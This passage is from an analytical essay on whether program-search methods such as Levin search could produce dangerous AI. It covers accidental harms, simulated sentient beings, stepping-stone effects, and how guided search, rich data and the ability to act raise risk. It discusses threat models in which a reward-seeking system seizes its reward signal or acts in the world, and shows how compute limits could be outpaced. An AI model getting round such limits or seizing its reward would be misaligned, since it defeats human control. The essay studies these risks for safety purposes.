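| 40 bits | 10^12 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 60 bits | 10^18 | 4 × 10^8 |
| 80 bits | 10^24 | 400 |
| 90 bits | 10^27 | none |

Almost all programs are longer than 90 bits, so the search never starts them. The argument that a universal searcher runs most programs, and so must sooner or later run a dangerous one, therefore applies only to exact Solomonoff induction.

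The programs most likely to be dangerous by accident are probably those that run for a very long time relative to their length, such as a simple world in which something intelligent eventually develops. Practical methods cut these off first. The shortest version of the Game of Life that Xu mentions is 48 bits long, so the search would run it for almost 2 × 10^12 steps. At one step per cell, that is enough for nearly two million generations on a grid of a million cells. But Xu's guess for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life adds another 64 bits, and the search wouldn't start the resulting 112-bit program.

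A method that reaches longer programs has to select which ones to run, so the risk depends on what it selects for. A search that favours programs good at planning or at predicting people is more likely to run a dangerous one than a search that chooses blindly.

Programs can also do ordinary damage without being intelligent. In a language with access to files, a command that deletes everything on a disk may be only a few characters long, short enough for a blind search to find easily. This is the most realistic accident for a small searcher and the easiest to prevent, since designers can leave such commands out of the language, as Özkural did with Gigamachine.

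### Sentient beings inside the hypotheses

Cutting a program off from files and networks protects people outside the computer, but it wouldn't help any sentient beings simulated inside the program. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky remarks that Solomonoff induction, taken literally, would create infinitely many sentient beings, including every one that a program can simulate, all "trapped inside the computations". He adds that this hardly seems ethical, so we should be glad the method is only a formalism.

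The remark assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a thinking being has experiences of its own. If so, running the hypotheses is enough to cause the harm, even without hostile goals or an escape.

Limits on length and running time greatly weaken this concern, just as they reduce the risk of accidents. A short program may be able to produce minds by starting from simple laws and letting them evolve, but this takes far too long. Including a ready-made mind may make the program quick, but also makes it very long. In his second comment, Pearson made the related point that predicting another learner requires knowing its starting state, its learning method and the experiences that gave it its beliefs. Learners are therefore not simple, and he expected a predictor strongly biased toward simplicity to spend a long time underestimating how complicated people are.

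The concern is harder to dismiss for a powerful system that models people on purpose. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be an especially bad failure if an AI's models of people were themselves people, and that the most accurate possible model of a person will probably tend to be a person. pnrjulius objected that a map is never the territory. That is true of a city, but simulating a calculation actually performs it, and the dispute is about whether a mind is more like a city or a calculation.

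Most predictions about people don't require such detail. A baker can predict how much bread customers will buy without simulating their brains. Solomonoff induction gives no extra weight to such shortcuts, because it ignores running time. If the shortest program that fits the sales figures simulates the customers, that program gets the most weight. A system with limited computation has to use shortcuts, so the problem becomes more serious as more computation becomes available.

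Designers also have no test for whether a program has experiences. One commenter had never seen a definition of consciousness that would commit anyone to predicting a particular experimental result. Another thought consciousness was a matter of degree, and pnrjulius then asked whether our present computers might be slightly conscious. Without a test, nobody can calculate a safe limit on a program's length and running time. Still, a program of a dozen instructions is unlikely to have experiences unless almost every computation has some.

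### Small successes as steps towards stronger systems

A harmless program could contribute to harm by showing others how to build a stronger one. A commenter called bambi, who thought the fears about AI were "lunacy", argued that by their own reasoning, the people who held those fears made their own deaths more likely with every hint they gave to bright children with computers.

The argument is stronger if the ideal methods give builders useful guidance, and Yudkowsky argues that they do. Once we can write a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, he says, we understand what kind of work the solution involves and can look for an efficient way to do it. His example is chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game well, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later described how one could. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue adds that finding an efficient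 method may take new insights, or even a new way of thinking about the problem.

gjm thinks the comparison with chess makes Solomonoff induction look closer to practice than it is. Shannon described a method that would play perfectly with an enormous but finite amount of computation, and a weaker one that machines of his time could partly carry out. gjm distinguishes six stages in solving a problem:

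0. Nobody has any idea how to do it.
1. We could do it with infinite computation.
2. We could do it with an unimaginably large but finite amount.
3. We could do it if we turned the universe into a computer.
4. We could do it with several orders of magnitude more computation than we have.
5. We can do it with realistic resources.

Each step may take an advance of comparable size. Solomonoff induction gets us only from stage 0 to stage 1.

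Another commenter, John_Maxwell, doubts that a practical solution usually resembles the one that would work with unlimited computing power. One can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is correct. For 20 items, that can take up to 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, attempts, while a good sorting method needs fewer than 100 comparisons and works differently. If learning is like sorting, we can learn little about how to build a powerful learner from a small success with Levin search. Finding a 33-bit program this way doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a 512-bit program unless someone also changes the method.

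Levin tree search is some evidence on the other side, because it makes practical use of a formula from an impractical method. But it needed neural networks, which researchers had developed for other purposes. The formula may have sped up progress on puzzles without much effect on AI in general.

LessWrong users discussed a related project in June 2009, under a post called *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* EURISKO, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. The argument about stepping stones applies more directly to such a program than to plain Levin search, which follows the same schedule however many problems it has solved. An improvement to EURISKO's rules could change how it searched for the next improvement, and a working copy would have given other programmers a design to extend.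 But almost thirty years had passed since the original without any disaster, so a faithful copy was unlikely to be dangerous by itself, and the risk lay in what people might add to it.

Small steps may also be necessary for safety. One commenter on the 2008 story asked whether engineers could have built jet planes without first building propeller planes, or modern computers without calculators. The commenter expected people to make many mistakes and set off any traps on the way to general AI. pnrjulius agreed that technology usually grows by tinkering, which means making mistakes, but the stakes of each mistake rise as the technology improves.

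This is a reason to study weak systems while mistakes do little harm, but only if the weak systems can show the faults that people fear in strong ones. The Pacman agent had no way to take over its reward signal, so studying it could not show anyone how to prevent that. A small success could make the future more or less dangerous, depending on whether it does more to make later systems powerful or to help people control them. For searchers that find only very short programs, both effects are probably slight.

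### What would raise the risk

Guiding the search would change these estimates most. A learned model could guide Levin search by giving each possible next bit of a program a probability, much as the policy guides Levin tree search. The table shows how this would affect the search for a 512-bit program, the estimated size of a compact ray tracer, if the program needs 2.8 million steps to print three frames.

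| Average probability the guide gives the right bit | Equivalent length in a blind search | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no guidance) | 512 bits | about 10^160 |
| 80% | 165 bits | about 10^56 |
| 90% | 78 bits | 7 × 10^29 |
| 95% | 38 bits | 7 × 10^17 |

At 90%, the search would still take about 1,500 times as much computation as the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. At 95%, a computer that performed 10^18 steps per second could finish in under a second. A modest improvement in the guide can therefore turn an impossible search into an easy one. (These figures leave out the work of running the guide itself.)

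A guide this good supplies about 474 of the program's 512 bits, so most of what looks like inference from three frames comes from the data that trained the guide. For safety, however, it doesn't matter whether a dangerous ability came from the three frames or from the training data.

More computation has a larger effect when the search is guided. If the guide assigns 95% probability to each correct bit, doubling the computing budget lets the search reach programs about 13 bits longer, compared with one bit longer without a guide. If budgets grow fivefold in a year, the gain is about 31 bits instead of 2.3.

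Phillip Huggan, one of the 2008 commenters, proposed calculating the shortest time in which the most powerful computers not under surveillance could run a general AI, and building computers that break down before then. He also suggested limiting how many machines could work together on one task. taryneast replied that nobody would pay for such defences until events had proved them necessary, by which time it would be too late. Guided search can also find in 10^18 steps a program that another method takes 10^160 steps to find, so a limit that is safe today could become unsafe when someone publishes a better guide.

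Rich data would help a system understand both physics and people. A commenter doubted that an AI could infer human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many different alien species might have made the same video, but still wouldn't have tried the experiment without a proof. Even if the video revealed the air, the light and the colours its makers can see, these details would fit many kinds of minds and wouldn't show how to manipulate them. Polymeron thought the inferred physics might give weak hints, but that internet access would supply everything the AI needed. Pearson's three frames are therefore a much safer input than a large collection of text, even for the same learner.

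In the earlier formula, better guidance and more computation mainly raise p, the chance that a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Rich data and an ability to act can also raise q. A program that prints a theory of gravity can do little unless someone uses its output, but one that sends messages, moves money or runs other programs can use what it has learned directly, and pursuing a goal such as AIXI's reward could lead it to do so.

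A learner that acts can also get data that is hard to get by watching. pnrjulius pointed out that learning what dropping a rock does requires comparing a dropped rock with one that isn't dropped. Another commenter noted that many theories may fit the existing results, and that telling them apart can take new equipment and time. Experiments aren't always necessary, since astronomers learn about stars without experimenting on them. But a system that can choose its own experiments doesn't have to wait for a useful comparison to occur naturally, so connecting a learner to the world can raise both p and q.
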